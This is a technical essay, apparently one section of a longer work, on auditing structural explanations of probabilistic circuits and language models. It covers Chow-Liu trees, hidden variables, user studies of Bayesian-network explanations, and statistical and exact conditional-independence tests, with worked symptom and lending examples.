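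Even a single conditional probability from a language model can depend on the method used to obtain it. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, used language models to fill in the probability tables of 80 published Bayesian networks. Most models did better than a table of equal probabilities when they wrote out their estimates as numbers, but the probabilities the models gave to answer tokens such as "True" did worse than random numbers. The researchers supplied each network's graph, so the finished network obeys the graph's independences whether or not the language model does.

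An apparent inconsistency can also come from the measurement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes to estimate the joint probability of two statements from a model's activations. Reversing the order of the statements changed the conditional probabilities calculated from these estimates. The paper warns against concluding that the model itself has an order-dependent joint distribution.

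### Larger models

None of this work examines the independence structure of a frontier model. The clearest evidence for factored representations comes from small networks trained on artificial data, mostly on sequences of eight tokens, although longer ones gave similar results. The researchers knew the factors in advance, and Shai and colleagues acknowledge that finding unknown factors will require new tools. The language models in the Gibbs experiments had at most 32 billion parameters.

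Shai and colleagues argue that frontier models should factor. With 20 three-state factors, a joint representation would need about 3.5 billion dimensions and a factored one only 40, so a large model of a complicated world can't store everything jointly. This is a good reason to expect compression, but the model's factors might not match the true independences in the world. The small networks could add dimensions when factoring hurt their predictions, but a frontier model may lack the spare dimensions to do this for most of what it represents. If so, the false independences that appear early in training could last much longer in large models.

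## How much an explanation can leave out

A transformer that tracks related factors separately saves dimensions but loses some of the dependence between them. Shortening a structural explanation involves a similar trade, which we can calculate exactly for a small model. The size of a graph is its number of edges, or the number of probabilities needed to fill in its tables. The cost is the information lost, which is the divergence from the model to the closest distribution that obeys the graph. For the three-symptom model, with the patient type left out, the figures are:

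| Edges among the three symptoms | Probabilities needed | Information lost, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.731 |
| One | 4 | 0.411 |
| Two | 5 | 0.091 |
| Three | 7 | 0 |

The first two edges each recover 0.320 bits, the mutual information of any two symptoms, but the third recovers only 0.091. Deleting one edge from the full graph therefore loses only 0.091 bits, while deleting a second loses another 0.320, three and a half times as much.

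### Chow-Liu trees

Thirty symptoms have 435 possible edges, far too many for anyone to try every graph. In 1968, Chow and Liu showed that the problem becomes easy if the graph has to be a tree, meaning that its edges connect all the variables without forming a loop. *The Recovery of Causal Poly-Trees from Statistical Data* (2013) summarises their algorithm:

1. Calculate the mutual information of every pair of variables.
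2. Put the two pairs with the most mutual information into the tree.
3. Take the next pair and add it, unless it would close a loop.
4. Repeat step 3 until the tree has one edge fewer than it has variables.

It is enough to look at pairs because each variable in a tree, apart from the first, has exactly one parent. Its share of the loss is the information that all the earlier variables give about it, minus the information that its parent gives. The first of these amounts adds up to the same total for every tree, namely the loss of the graph without edges. Therefore

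information lost by a tree = information lost with no edges − sum of the mutual information along its edges.

The tree with the largest sum loses the least. According to *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models* (2010), finding it takes time proportional to m² log m for m variables.

In the lending model, group and postcode share 0.278 bits of mutual information, postcode and approval share 0.119, and group and approval share 0.042. The algorithm links the first two pairs and skips the third because it would close a loop. The resulting chain, from group to postcode to approval, loses no information.

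In the three-symptom model, every pair shares 0.320 bits, so any two edges give the same loss, 0.731 − 2 × 0.320 = 0.091 bits. This is the two-edge graph in the table. The three possible trees have fever, cough or fatigue in the middle, and the algorithm's choice among them depends on something arbitrary, such as the order of the columns. A doctor who sees fever in the middle might wrongly think that it has a special role in the model. With ten symptoms of the same kind, 100 million trees tie for the lowest loss.

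The graph that loses the least information may be the wrong one for its reader. Suppose a bank's board wants a single-edge graph of the lending model. Keeping the edge between group and postcode loses the least, 0.119 bits, but the graph implies that approval depends on neither. Keeping the edge between postcode and approval loses 0.278 bits and shows the board that approval depends on postcode.

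### Hidden variables as compression

The graph with arrows from the patient type to each symptom loses no information. With three symptoms, it needs seven probabilities, as many as the full table. With ten symptoms, it needs 21 (one for the type and two for each symptom), while the full table needs 1,023. The best tree over the ten symptoms alone needs 19 probabilities and loses 1.43 bits. Leaving out the hidden variable therefore saves two probabilities but loses more than fifteen times as much information as it does with three symptoms.

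Karanam and colleagues, who developed ExSPN, consider hidden variables uninterpretable, and there is a good case for their view. A doctor can't look up a patient's type in the records, so "the symptoms are independent given the type" is hard to check or apply to a patient. A large circuit may have thousands of hidden variables, and another circuit for the same distribution may have different ones.

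But an explanation loses information when it replaces a hidden variable with an observed one. Using "fever" in place of the patient type gives the two-edge tree with fever in the middle, which loses 0.091 bits. With ten symptoms, the same replacement loses 1.43 bits. A graph over the ten symptoms can avoid any loss, but only with all 45 possible edges, because any two symptoms remain dependent even when the other eight are known.

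Readers can also understand a hidden variable that has no name. Two sentences describe the ten-symptom model completely: "There are two equally common kinds of patient. Each symptom occurs in 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, and is otherwise unrelated to the rest." An explanation should probably keep a hidden variable when its effects are this easy to describe. For a circuit with thousands of hidden variables, observable labels may be the only practical choice, but the explanation should then report how much information the labels leave out.

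### Deleting independences and deleting dependences

Deleting a true independence from a list makes the explanation less complete, but the rest is still true. Deleting a dependence makes the explanation unsound. The two are easy to confuse because removing an edge from a graph adds a claim of independence, whereas removing an item from a list only takes one away. Removing "approval is independent of group given postcode" from a list about the lending model leaves nothing false in the list. Removing the edge between postcode and approval from the graph falsely implies that postcode doesn't matter.

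ExSPN's pruning removes whole rules that cover too few cases or have poor labels. This makes the explanation less complete but can't make a true rule false. It also leaves some false rules in place, as the label "fever" showed. Shortening a label is riskier. In the model with 11 symptoms, cutting "fever and headache" to "fever" turns a nearly true claim about cough and fatigue into a clearly false one.

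Pruning rules that cover few cases can mislead readers even when every remaining rule is true. Suppose a tree has one branch for the 99% of patients who don't take a drug, where rash and allergy are independent, and another for the 1% who do, where they are dependent. If each branch must cover at least 2% of cases, the second branch is removed. A doctor who remembers the remaining rule as "allergy has nothing to do with rash" would be wrong about the patients who take the drug, who are the ones at risk. A pruned explanation should therefore list the cases it no longer covers.

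A compression ratio doesn't measure how much information an explanation leaves out. ExSPN's filter reduced one set of rules from 342 to 23, a ratio of about 15 to 1, but it would be the same whether the deleted rules were trivial or important. The three possible one-edge graphs of the lending model are the same size, yet they lose 0.119, 0.278 and 0.355 bits.

Measuring the information lost also doesn't show whether an explanation has left out an independence. One could instead count how many more probabilities the reader needs to specify the model. If the explanation omits that approval and group are independent given postcode, the reader needs seven probabilities for the lending model instead of five.

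### How people read a graph

Even a perfect graph helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) reviews experiments that test whether they do. In one, participants chose between causal models using abstract variables and plenty of data. To choose correctly, they had to see that fixing the middle variable of a chain blocks the first variable's influence on the last, and about two thirds consistently did. When the relationships are less certain and participants have to reason within a graph instead of choosing between graphs, they reliably treat variables as dependent where the graph implies independence.

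In an experiment by Park and Sloman, participants judged how likely one effect of a known cause was, then learned that another effect was absent. According to the graph, this should not have changed their judgement. The average judgement fell from 75.8 to 66.5 when both effects shared a mechanism, such as strong sunlight leading people to wear both sunglasses and long sleeves, but only from 75.1 to 72.0 when the mechanisms differed.

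One explanation for why people seem to ignore independences in a causal graph is that they add hidden causes of their own. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of a graph in which jogging causes both fitness and weight loss. Someone who knows that cycling also affects both will expect fitness and weight loss to be related even among people who jog equally often. *A Rational Distributed Process-level Account of Independence Judgment* (2018) describes a related view, that people respect independences once researchers have correctly identified the causal model those people have in mind. Ambuehl and colleagues don't think any single account fits all the evidence.

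Leaving a hidden variable out of an explanation therefore doesn't stop readers from imagining one. Sometimes this helps. A doctor who doubts that cough and fatigue are unrelated among feverish patients is misreading the two-edge tree but is right about the three-symptom model. But it could also lead a regulator to reject a true statement, such as that approval and group are independent given postcode.

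### Studies of explanations for Bayesian networks

The best evidence on whether explanations improve people's answers comes from Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*. They randomly assigned 124 people, most with little or no experience of Bayesian networks, to see a network with verbal explanations, visual explanations using colour and animation, both, or neither. All participants passed a short tutorial before answering multiple-choice questions about two small networks, one about a fictitious skin condition.

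All three formats helped with questions about how much an observation matters, which paths carry its influence and how it interacts with other observations. The average gain was 0.21 to 0.51 marks per question, with one mark for a correct answer. But none detectably helped with the questions closest to judging independence, which asked whether a new observation would raise, lower or not change a probability, given what was already known. Participants had to work this out from the network's paths, and Nyberg and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the limited training.

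Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, recruited 124 people. After a short introduction and a five-question quiz, each participant saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. In one scenario, the evidence raised the probability of severe damage from 12.8% to 55.3%. Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

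These results are weaker than they look. The analysis covers only 88 participants, because the researchers excluded 25 who scored below four out of five on the quiz and 11 others for rushing or poor-quality answers. The study had no separate control group, and the rating questions changed once the explanation appeared, so it can't show how much of the reported benefit came from the explanation and how much from a second look at the same case.

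The explanations in that study came from the method in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024), which finds chains of reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion and ranks them by strength. An explanation loses nothing by omitting a chain that d-separation blocks, because that chain has zero strength, but it does lose something by omitting a weak one. In the paper's own evaluation, 25 people with computing or engineering backgrounds found these explanations significantly more useful than those from an older method.

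*What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 20 people about a network for a homicide case and four explanations of it. The bare network and an explanation built around scenarios got the most votes for being easy to understand. Thirteen couldn't reach a conclusion from a table with three levels of detail. The survey measured only how well people thought they understood, and the homicide example came from research on the scenario method, which may have favoured the scenario explanation.

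There is less evidence about rules. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) lists six experiments that varied the complexity of decision rules, such as rules linking the weather to an alien's food preferences. These rules state which things go together, so even good results wouldn't show that people can use a rule about independence.

### Would readers notice a false explanation?

No study seems to have given people a false statement about a model's independences and checked whether they noticed. The studies by Nyberg, Babakov, Butz and their colleagues all used explanations meant to be correct. Some of Babakov and colleagues' participants did notice that the text described a "weak" effect while the diagram showed a large change in probability. The two differed because the text covered one chain of reasoning and the diagram covered all the evidence together.

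Research on other kinds of explanation suggests that readers of a pruned tree may draw unsupported conclusions about what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people accurate explanations of medical models and asked them about facts that the explanations did and didn't contain. For the easiest format, a picture of how two features affect a prediction, 85% answered correctly about what it contained. But when the right answer was "cannot infer from the explanation", no more than 39% chose it for any format. Those who got this wrong were also more confident than those who got it right.

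In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people became worse at detecting a language model's wrong answers as explanations became more convincing. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) used incorrect explanations in a 20-participant study of self-driving cars, but examined how they affected feelings of safety and comfort.

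Careful reading can't solve the problem either. Xuan and colleagues describe work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who built explanations that hide a model's unfairness even from readers who interpret them correctly. Similarly, a doctor couldn't tell from the two-edge tree alone that it is false, and would need to see the model's own probabilities.

### Clinicians, regulators and engineers

A clinician has little time and one patient to think about, so a short explanation that omits some true independences may be fine. But the two-edge tree with fever in the middle is too short, because the clinician also relies on conditional probabilities, and the tree badly overstates the chance of fatigue in a feverish patient without a cough.

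A regulator can spend weeks on a model and use software to search a long list, so brevity matters less than soundness. The regulator should also see what the pruning removed, in case that includes an alarming independence or a small group of people. An engineer debugging a circuit needs the hidden components and their weights, even if nobody can name them. Hennessy and colleagues recommend choosing what an explanation contains to suit its purpose and reader, but note that many explanations of Bayesian networks have never been thoroughly evaluated.

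Most of the evidence comes from people who are not among these readers. Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that paid online participants differ from people who work with such networks, and the trial in which explanations had no demonstrable effect on clinicians' trust involved only 16 medical experts. An explanation could serve several kinds of reader by starting with a short version and giving the details in further levels. The table in Butz and colleagues' survey was designed this way, but 13 of the 20 participants could not understand it, and several found its levels confusing even though the researchers had explained how to read them.

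## Testing an explanation against the model

Readers can't tell from a structural explanation alone whether it is true, so checking it requires comparing it with the model's probabilities. The two-edge tree with fever in the middle is a good test case. It implies that cough and fatigue are independent given fever, which is false in the three-symptom model, so a useful test should reject the tree. The table lists six kinds of test, roughly from weakest to strongest.

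| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count the rules | The method turned every product node into a rule | Whether any rule is true |
| Rebuild the circuit's graph | The explanation kept the circuit's layout | Whether the labels are right |
| Compare predictions | The explanation gives roughly the model's answers | Whether the independences hold |
| Test samples drawn from the model | Any dependence is probably below a certain size | Very small dependences, and those in rare cases |
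| Query the model exactly | The independence holds in the learned distribution, within the tolerance | How the model computes its answers |
| Intervene on internal parts | A part of the machinery does what the explanation claims | Which independences the unaltered model contains |

### Counts, rebuilt graphs and predictions

Karanam and colleagues relied on the two weakest tests. They reported one rule per product node and proved that the CSI-tree is enough to rebuild the circuit's graph. A circuit with random weights would pass both, because neither test uses the model's probabilities.

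Comparing predictions uses the model's probabilities, but it can miss a false claim of independence. Suppose a clinic predicts fatigue from the other two symptoms.

| Other symptoms | Fatigue in the model | Fatigue in the two-edge tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Fever only | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Cough only | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.11 | 0.18 |

If the clinic only asks whether fatigue is more likely than not, the tree gives the same answer as the model for the 82% of patients who have both symptoms or neither. For the other 18%, fatigue and no fatigue are equally likely under the model. The tree therefore never contradicts the model on this question, even though the independence it implies is false.

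The result also depends on which cases are compared. In Eshbaugh's experiment on Californian house prices, a linear formula accounted for about 65% of the variation in a neural network's predictions for homes in the middle income range, but only 29% in the poorest tenth. The insurance experiment showed that we also need to test separately whether an explanation matches the model and whether it is true of the data.

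### Matching answers for different reasons

Some auditors can't open the model they are auditing, so they study a similar open model instead. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how far this works for eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and compared the models in three ways:

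- Predictions: how strongly each model favours "yes" over "no".
- Attributions: how much this preference changes when one deletes part of the prompt.
- Attention: how much weight the model's attention mechanism gives to each part of the prompt.

The table gives the median agreement between pairs of models, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The attention figures cover only open models.

| What they compared | Deleting sentences | Deleting single words |
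|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Attributions | 0.451 | 0.168 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Attention in one model with attributions in another | 0.002 | 0.002 |

For sentences, shuffled attributions gave an agreement of 0.175, and repeated runs gave at least 0.913. An agreement of 0.451 is therefore well above chance but far from the best possible.

Attributions are the closest of these measures to a test of independence. If deleting a sentence never changes the answer, the sentence carries no information about the answer in that model. Two models can give similar answers while relying on different sentences, so an auditor shouldn't assume that an independence found in an open model also holds in a closed one. Even high agreement on attention doesn't justify that assumption, because attention gives almost no indication of which sentences matter.

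Part of the agreement on predictions comes from both models answering correctly. When Chlenski and colleagues considered only questions that both models got right, agreement on predictions fell to about 0.2 and agreement on attributions rose above 0.5. An open model can sometimes identify the sentence that most influences a closed model. When a single sentence strongly supported Qwen 2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance. In the remaining cases, it did so 47% of the time. The researchers had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give users the probabilities the method needs.

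### Samples drawn from the model

An auditor who can generate cases from a model can test an independence the way a statistician would with a table of records, except that the auditor can always generate more records. The results apply only to the model, so generated patients can show that cough and fatigue are dependent in the model, but not whether they are dependent in real patients.

A likelihood-ratio test of the two-edge tree works as follows. The auditor generates N patients, separates those with and without fever, and calculates the conditional mutual information of cough and fatigue from their shares, in nats. The test statistic is

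G = 2N × estimated conditional mutual information.

If cough and fatigue were independent given fever, G would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each value of fever. G would exceed 5.99 in about 5% of samples, so the test rejects independence when G is above 5.99.

In the model, the true conditional mutual information is 0.063 nats. This shifts the distribution of G upwards by an amount called the noncentrality, here 2N × 0.063. For G to exceed 5.99 in 90% of samples, the noncentrality has to be 12.65, so N must be 12.65 / 0.126, or about 100 patients. The approximation is rough at this size, because independence would imply fewer than two feverish patients with neither of the other symptoms. A cautious auditor could find the right threshold by simulation or generate more patients.

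Having more patients can also cause a problem, because the test then rejects independence even when the dependence is tiny. In the earlier two-coin circuit, with weights of 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, the coins share only 0.0003 bits of information, but about 26,000 tosses are enough to reject independence with 90% power. With a million, the test would detect dependences below 0.00001 bits and reject almost every independence in a learned model. The auditor should therefore estimate the size of the dependence and compare it with the tolerance. For the two-edge tree, 10,000 patients give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.08 to 0.10 bits, which is well above a tolerance of 0.01 bits.

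Testing for a dependence in a rare context requires enough samples from that context. In the drug example, where one patient in a hundred takes the drug, about 27 patients who take it are enough to detect the dependence between rash and allergy with 90% power. An auditor who generates patients at random needs about 2,700 to get that many. With a circuit, the auditor can fix "takes the drug" first and generate only about 27 patients.

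### Continuous variables

The test of the two-edge tree compares patients with the same value of fever. If the model records exact temperatures instead, no two patients share a value, and testing becomes much harder. Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018) that, without further assumptions, any test that keeps its false alarm rate to at most 5% for every such distribution has at most 5% power. A test that ignores the data and rejects independence at random 5% of the time has the same power.

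Suppose, for example, that cough and fatigue are dependent at every temperature in one model. A second model is the same except that the digits of the temperature from the twentieth decimal place onwards encode whether the patient has a cough. In the second model, the exact temperature determines whether the patient has a cough, so cough and fatigue are trivially independent given temperature. Samples from the two models are practically indistinguishable, so a test that rejects independence in the first model will also reject it in the second, where it is true.

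Practical tests avoid the problem by assuming, for instance, that patients with similar temperatures have similar symptoms. *Structural Conditional Independence Test via Neural Quantile Resolution* (Nguyen, Duong and Nguyen, 2026) describes the resulting compromise between a wide range of temperatures, which blurs a dependence that exists only in part of that range, and a narrow range, which contains too few patients.

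Access to the density removes much of the difficulty, because the auditor no longer needs several patients with the same temperature. The auditor can calculate an odds ratio at exactly 38.2 degrees by evaluating the density at that temperature for the four combinations of cough and fatigue.

The auditor can also use a conditional randomisation test, provided that the model allows sampling from its conditional distributions:

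1. Generate patients from the model and calculate some measure of the dependence between cough and fatigue.
2. Replace each patient's fatigue with a new draw from the model's distribution of fatigue given that patient's temperature alone.
3. Calculate the measure again, and repeat the replacement B times.
4. Count the number of times, k, that the measure was at least as large as in the original patients. The p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).

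If the independence holds, the original and redrawn fatigue values are interchangeable. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate then can't exceed the chosen level, as long as the draws come from the true conditional distribution. With ordinary data, nobody knows that distribution. *Score-based Generative Modeling for Conditional Independence Testing* (Ren, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion-type model to approximate it, then checks whether the model's samples resemble the data. An auditor who tests a circuit can skip both steps, because the circuit's own conditional distribution is the true one for this purpose.

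Running many tests produces false alarms. Thirty symptoms form 435 pairs, so if all were independent, tests at the 5% level would still reject independence for about 22 of them. The simplest correction divides the 5% level by 435. In the randomisation test, the p-value can't be smaller than 1 / (B + 1), where B is the number of repetitions, so reaching the corrected level takes at least 8,699 repetitions per pair.

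Even with full access to a density, an auditor can't prove independence by evaluating the density at separate points, because a dependence could exist in a narrow region between them. A dependence can also be confined to extreme values. If cough affects only the highest tenth of heart rates, a measure that averages over all heart rates will dilute the effect about tenfold. Nguyen and colleagues therefore compare the distributions at many quantiles, which also shows where the dependence lies.

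### Exact queries on circuits

Four marginal probabilities from a smooth and decomposable circuit are enough to test the two-edge tree without sampling. In the three-symptom model, fever has probability 0.5, fever with cough and fever with fatigue each have probability 0.41, and all three symptoms together have probability 0.365. If cough and fatigue were independent given fever, as the tree implies, 0.5 × 0.365 would equal 0.41 × 0.41. The products are 0.1825 and 0.1681, so cough and fatigue are not independent given fever. The same four probabilities determine the mutual information between cough and fatigue among feverish patients, which is 0.091 bits.

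This works for any label that fixes the values of some variables or limits them to ranges, because each condition affects only the leaves for one variable. Labels that count symptoms take more work because the auditor has to add up the results for every combination they cover, such as the 16 combinations covered by "at least three of these five symptoms". An ordinary conditional independence given 28 other symptoms is much harder to check, since it has to hold in about 268 million contexts.

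Some quantities need circuits with further properties. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (2024) notes that the conditions for basic queries such as marginals are well understood, and breaks more complex queries into simple operations, each with its own requirements. Vergari and others introduced this approach for probabilistic circuits in 2021. Mutual information between large groups of variables requires the logarithm of the circuit's output. According to *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023), calculating this logarithm is #P-hard unless the circuit is deterministic, so an efficient method for circuits in general is unlikely to exist.

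A circuit is deterministic if, for every complete combination of values, at most one branch of each sum node gives a probability above zero. The logarithm of a sum with a single non-zero term is the logarithm of that term, so the logarithm can pass down through the circuit. The three-symptom circuit isn't deterministic, because both patient types can have any combination of symptoms. The version with four branches, one for each combination of fever and cough, is deterministic and has the same distribution.

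| Quantity | What the circuit needs |
|---|---|
| Marginal and conditional probabilities | Smoothness and decomposability |
| Mutual information of two yes-or-no variables under one label | The same |
| Mutual information between large groups | Determinism as well, including after marginalisation |
| Divergence between two circuits | Determinism in both, and matching ways of splitting the variables |

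Marginalising can destroy determinism. Summing out fever in the four-branch circuit leaves two branches that allow a cough, so the logarithm no longer simplifies. Computing the divergence between two circuits also requires multiplying one circuit by the logarithm of the other, which is practical only if their product nodes divide the variables in compatible ways. *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2023) calculates mutual information exactly, using circuits that have the required properties because a compiler builds them that way from logical formulas. A circuit learned from hospital records usually lacks these properties.

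To test whether several groups of variables are independent under a label, the auditor can sample cases that meet the label. For each case, the auditor calculates the circuit's exact probability of the whole case and the product of its exact probabilities for the separate groups. The average logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second estimates the information lost by treating the groups as independent.

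In the exclusive-or example, every possible case has probability 0.25, while three separate fair coins would give it 0.125. The logarithm of the ratio is exactly 1 bit for every case, so one sample is enough to detect the dependence that all the pairwise checks miss. For the two-edge tree, the logarithms have a standard deviation of about 0.54 bits, so the average over a million samples has a standard error of about 0.0005 bits.

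### Intervening on internal parts

Testing an explanation that also describes the model's internal parts requires changing those parts. Suppose an explanation describes the first branch of the three-symptom circuit as "patients with fever". Setting that branch's weight to 1 and the other's to 0 produces a population in which 90% have a fever, so the description is only approximately right. The same intervention confirms that the symptoms are independent within the branch.

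Interventions can mislead when a model does the same thing in more than one way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, which is on or off, to two internal parts, A and B, and its output is on if either part is on. The output could be explained by A alone, by B alone, or by both. For each explanation, the network still gives the right output when the parts left out are switched off. Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't decide between A alone and B alone, because the two parts are interchangeable.

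One can distinguish the explanations by forcing A on while the input is off. The network's output is then on, but it would be off if the explanation that mentions only B were correct. Forcing B on rules out the explanation that mentions only A. The researchers knew which interventions to try in this example, and they acknowledge that finding the right ones in a large network is an open problem.

Circuits can have the same redundancy. If a sum node has two identical branches with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, deleting either one and raising the other's weight to 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Deleting both would break the circuit, even though each test alone might lead an engineer to conclude that the deleted branch does nothing. An auditor who only wants to know which independences hold doesn't have to decide which branch matters, because the original circuit and both pruned versions give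 the same answers to exact queries.

### Random baselines

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks should be tested on a network that can't contain what they are meant to detect. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

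In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers, or probes, to detect whether a film review was positive from the internal state of BERT, an older language model. They used 1,000 sentences and repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained network did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the researchers probed for parts of speech instead, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. Much of the information was already in the words and survived a pass through random layers.

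Independence statements need a baseline because most pairs of variables in a large model may be almost independent, in which case a statement chosen at random will usually be true. If 400 of the 435 pairs of symptoms share less than 0.01 bits of information under every label, a method that picks pairs and labels at random will be right about 92% of the time at that tolerance, and a method that scores 90% will be worse than random.

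Comparing a result with a baseline can also make it look better. According to ExSPN's rules for the Earthquake network, the other four variables are independent of one another once one knows whether the alarm sounded. Of the 12 rules, 10 passed the researchers' check, which held all the other variables fixed. Judging from the network's graph, the same kind of rules would get 5 of 6 pairs right with the alarm as the context, 3 with burglary or earthquake, and 2 with either neighbour's call. A context chosen at random would therefore score 50% on average, compared with ExSPN's 83%. ExSPN found the best context, though its two errors are serious.

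### What ExSPN's evaluation leaves open

Comparing rules with a known Bayesian network mixes the circuit's errors with ExSPN's. Each rule falls into one of four cases.

| | Rule is true of the circuit | Rule is false of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule agrees with the Bayesian network | The circuit and the explanation are both right | Two errors cancel out |
| Rule disagrees with the Bayesian network | The circuit is wrong, the explanation is right | The explanation is wrong |

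For example, burglary and earthquake may be independent in the Earthquake circuit when the alarm sounds. If so, ExSPN's rule correctly describes a mistake in the circuit that an auditor would want to know about. If the circuit does represent the dependence, the rule is false. The published score counts both cases as the same failure.

Exact queries could have separated them. Plants, the dataset with the most rules, has 70 yes-or-no variables and therefore 2,415 pairs. Checking every pair under each of the 342 rules would take about 850,000 passes through the circuit, which is modest for a circuit of this size. Checking only the pairs each rule mentions would take far fewer. The averages of logarithms described above would then test whether whole groups of variables are independent. They would also measure the harm done by inaccurate labels, which precision and recall don't.

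Karanam and colleagues also report how well each circuit predicts new data. This measures the quality of the circuit, not whether the explanation describes it correctly.

### Expert review and graded evidence

Several kinds of evidence can be combined into a grade. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, propose a scheme called TRUST, with five tiers:

1. The model predicts well, and the explanation is faithful to it and relevant to the task.
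2. Independent experts can review the results efficiently.
3. The results are stable and mean the same thing to everyone who uses them.
4. The method works on many datasets.
5. New experiments confirm what the method suggests.

They graded four methods, and none was robust on every tier. Iterative random forests, which search collections of decision trees for combinations of variables, did best and were rated robust on three tiers and partial on two. Yu helped develop all four methods, so independent graders might reach different conclusions.

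The fifth tier provides more evidence about the world than about the model. In a study of heart disease, laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene pairs that iterative random forests had suggested. With five cases, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 28% to 99%. In fruit flies, 16 of 20 suggested interactions matched published experiments, but this only checks them against existing knowledge. For an audit, the important parts of the scheme are faithfulness in the first tier and stability in the third, because an accurate explanation of a bad model could pass both and fail the fifth.

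The heart study also shows how to make expert review more informative. Biologists judged a list of genes and gene pairs that included middle-ranked and random candidates, without knowing which ones the method had ranked highly. The paper on ExSPN mentions no such controls for its expert's review of the gestational diabetes tree. If a doctor approves nine out of ten rules from ExSPN but also eight out of ten random rules, the approval is very weak evidence for ExSPN's rules.

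### What an audit report should state

A claim like "the explanation is 95% faithful" means almost nothing unless the reader knows what the auditor measured. An auditor who tested the two-edge tree on the three-symptom model could include the following entries in the report.

| Item | Entry for the two-edge tree |
|---|---|
| Object | The joint distribution of the three symptoms in one saved version of the circuit |
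| Claim | Cough and fatigue are independent given fever |
| Tolerance | 0.01 bits in each context, chosen before the test |
| Contexts tested | Patients with fever and patients without |
| Result | 0.091 bits in both contexts, by exact query, so the claim fails |
| Worst case | With fever but no cough, the tree gives fatigue a probability of 0.82 and the model gives 0.50 |
| Baseline | Without any label, cough and fatigue share 0.32 bits |
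| Stability | Refitting to 1,000 new patients would typically change the result by about 0.02 bits |

The auditor should choose the tolerance before testing, since it is easy to find one afterwards that a favoured explanation passes. The auditor should also include small groups in the list of contexts and report which groups they didn't test. If several explanations fit equally well, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. For the three-symptom model, that means reporting the tree with cough in the middle and the tree with fatigue in the middle, as well as the one with fever.

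Stability matters because a hospital will probably retrain its model. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the two-edge tree would pass on the current model but fail on roughly three in ten models refitted to 1,000 new patients. The auditor should test the old explanation against each retrained model and report the largest loss. Comparing the wording of the old and new explanations is a poor check, because retraining could move cough to the middle of the tree when the distribution has hardly changed, or leave the tree the same when a dependence has become much stronger.
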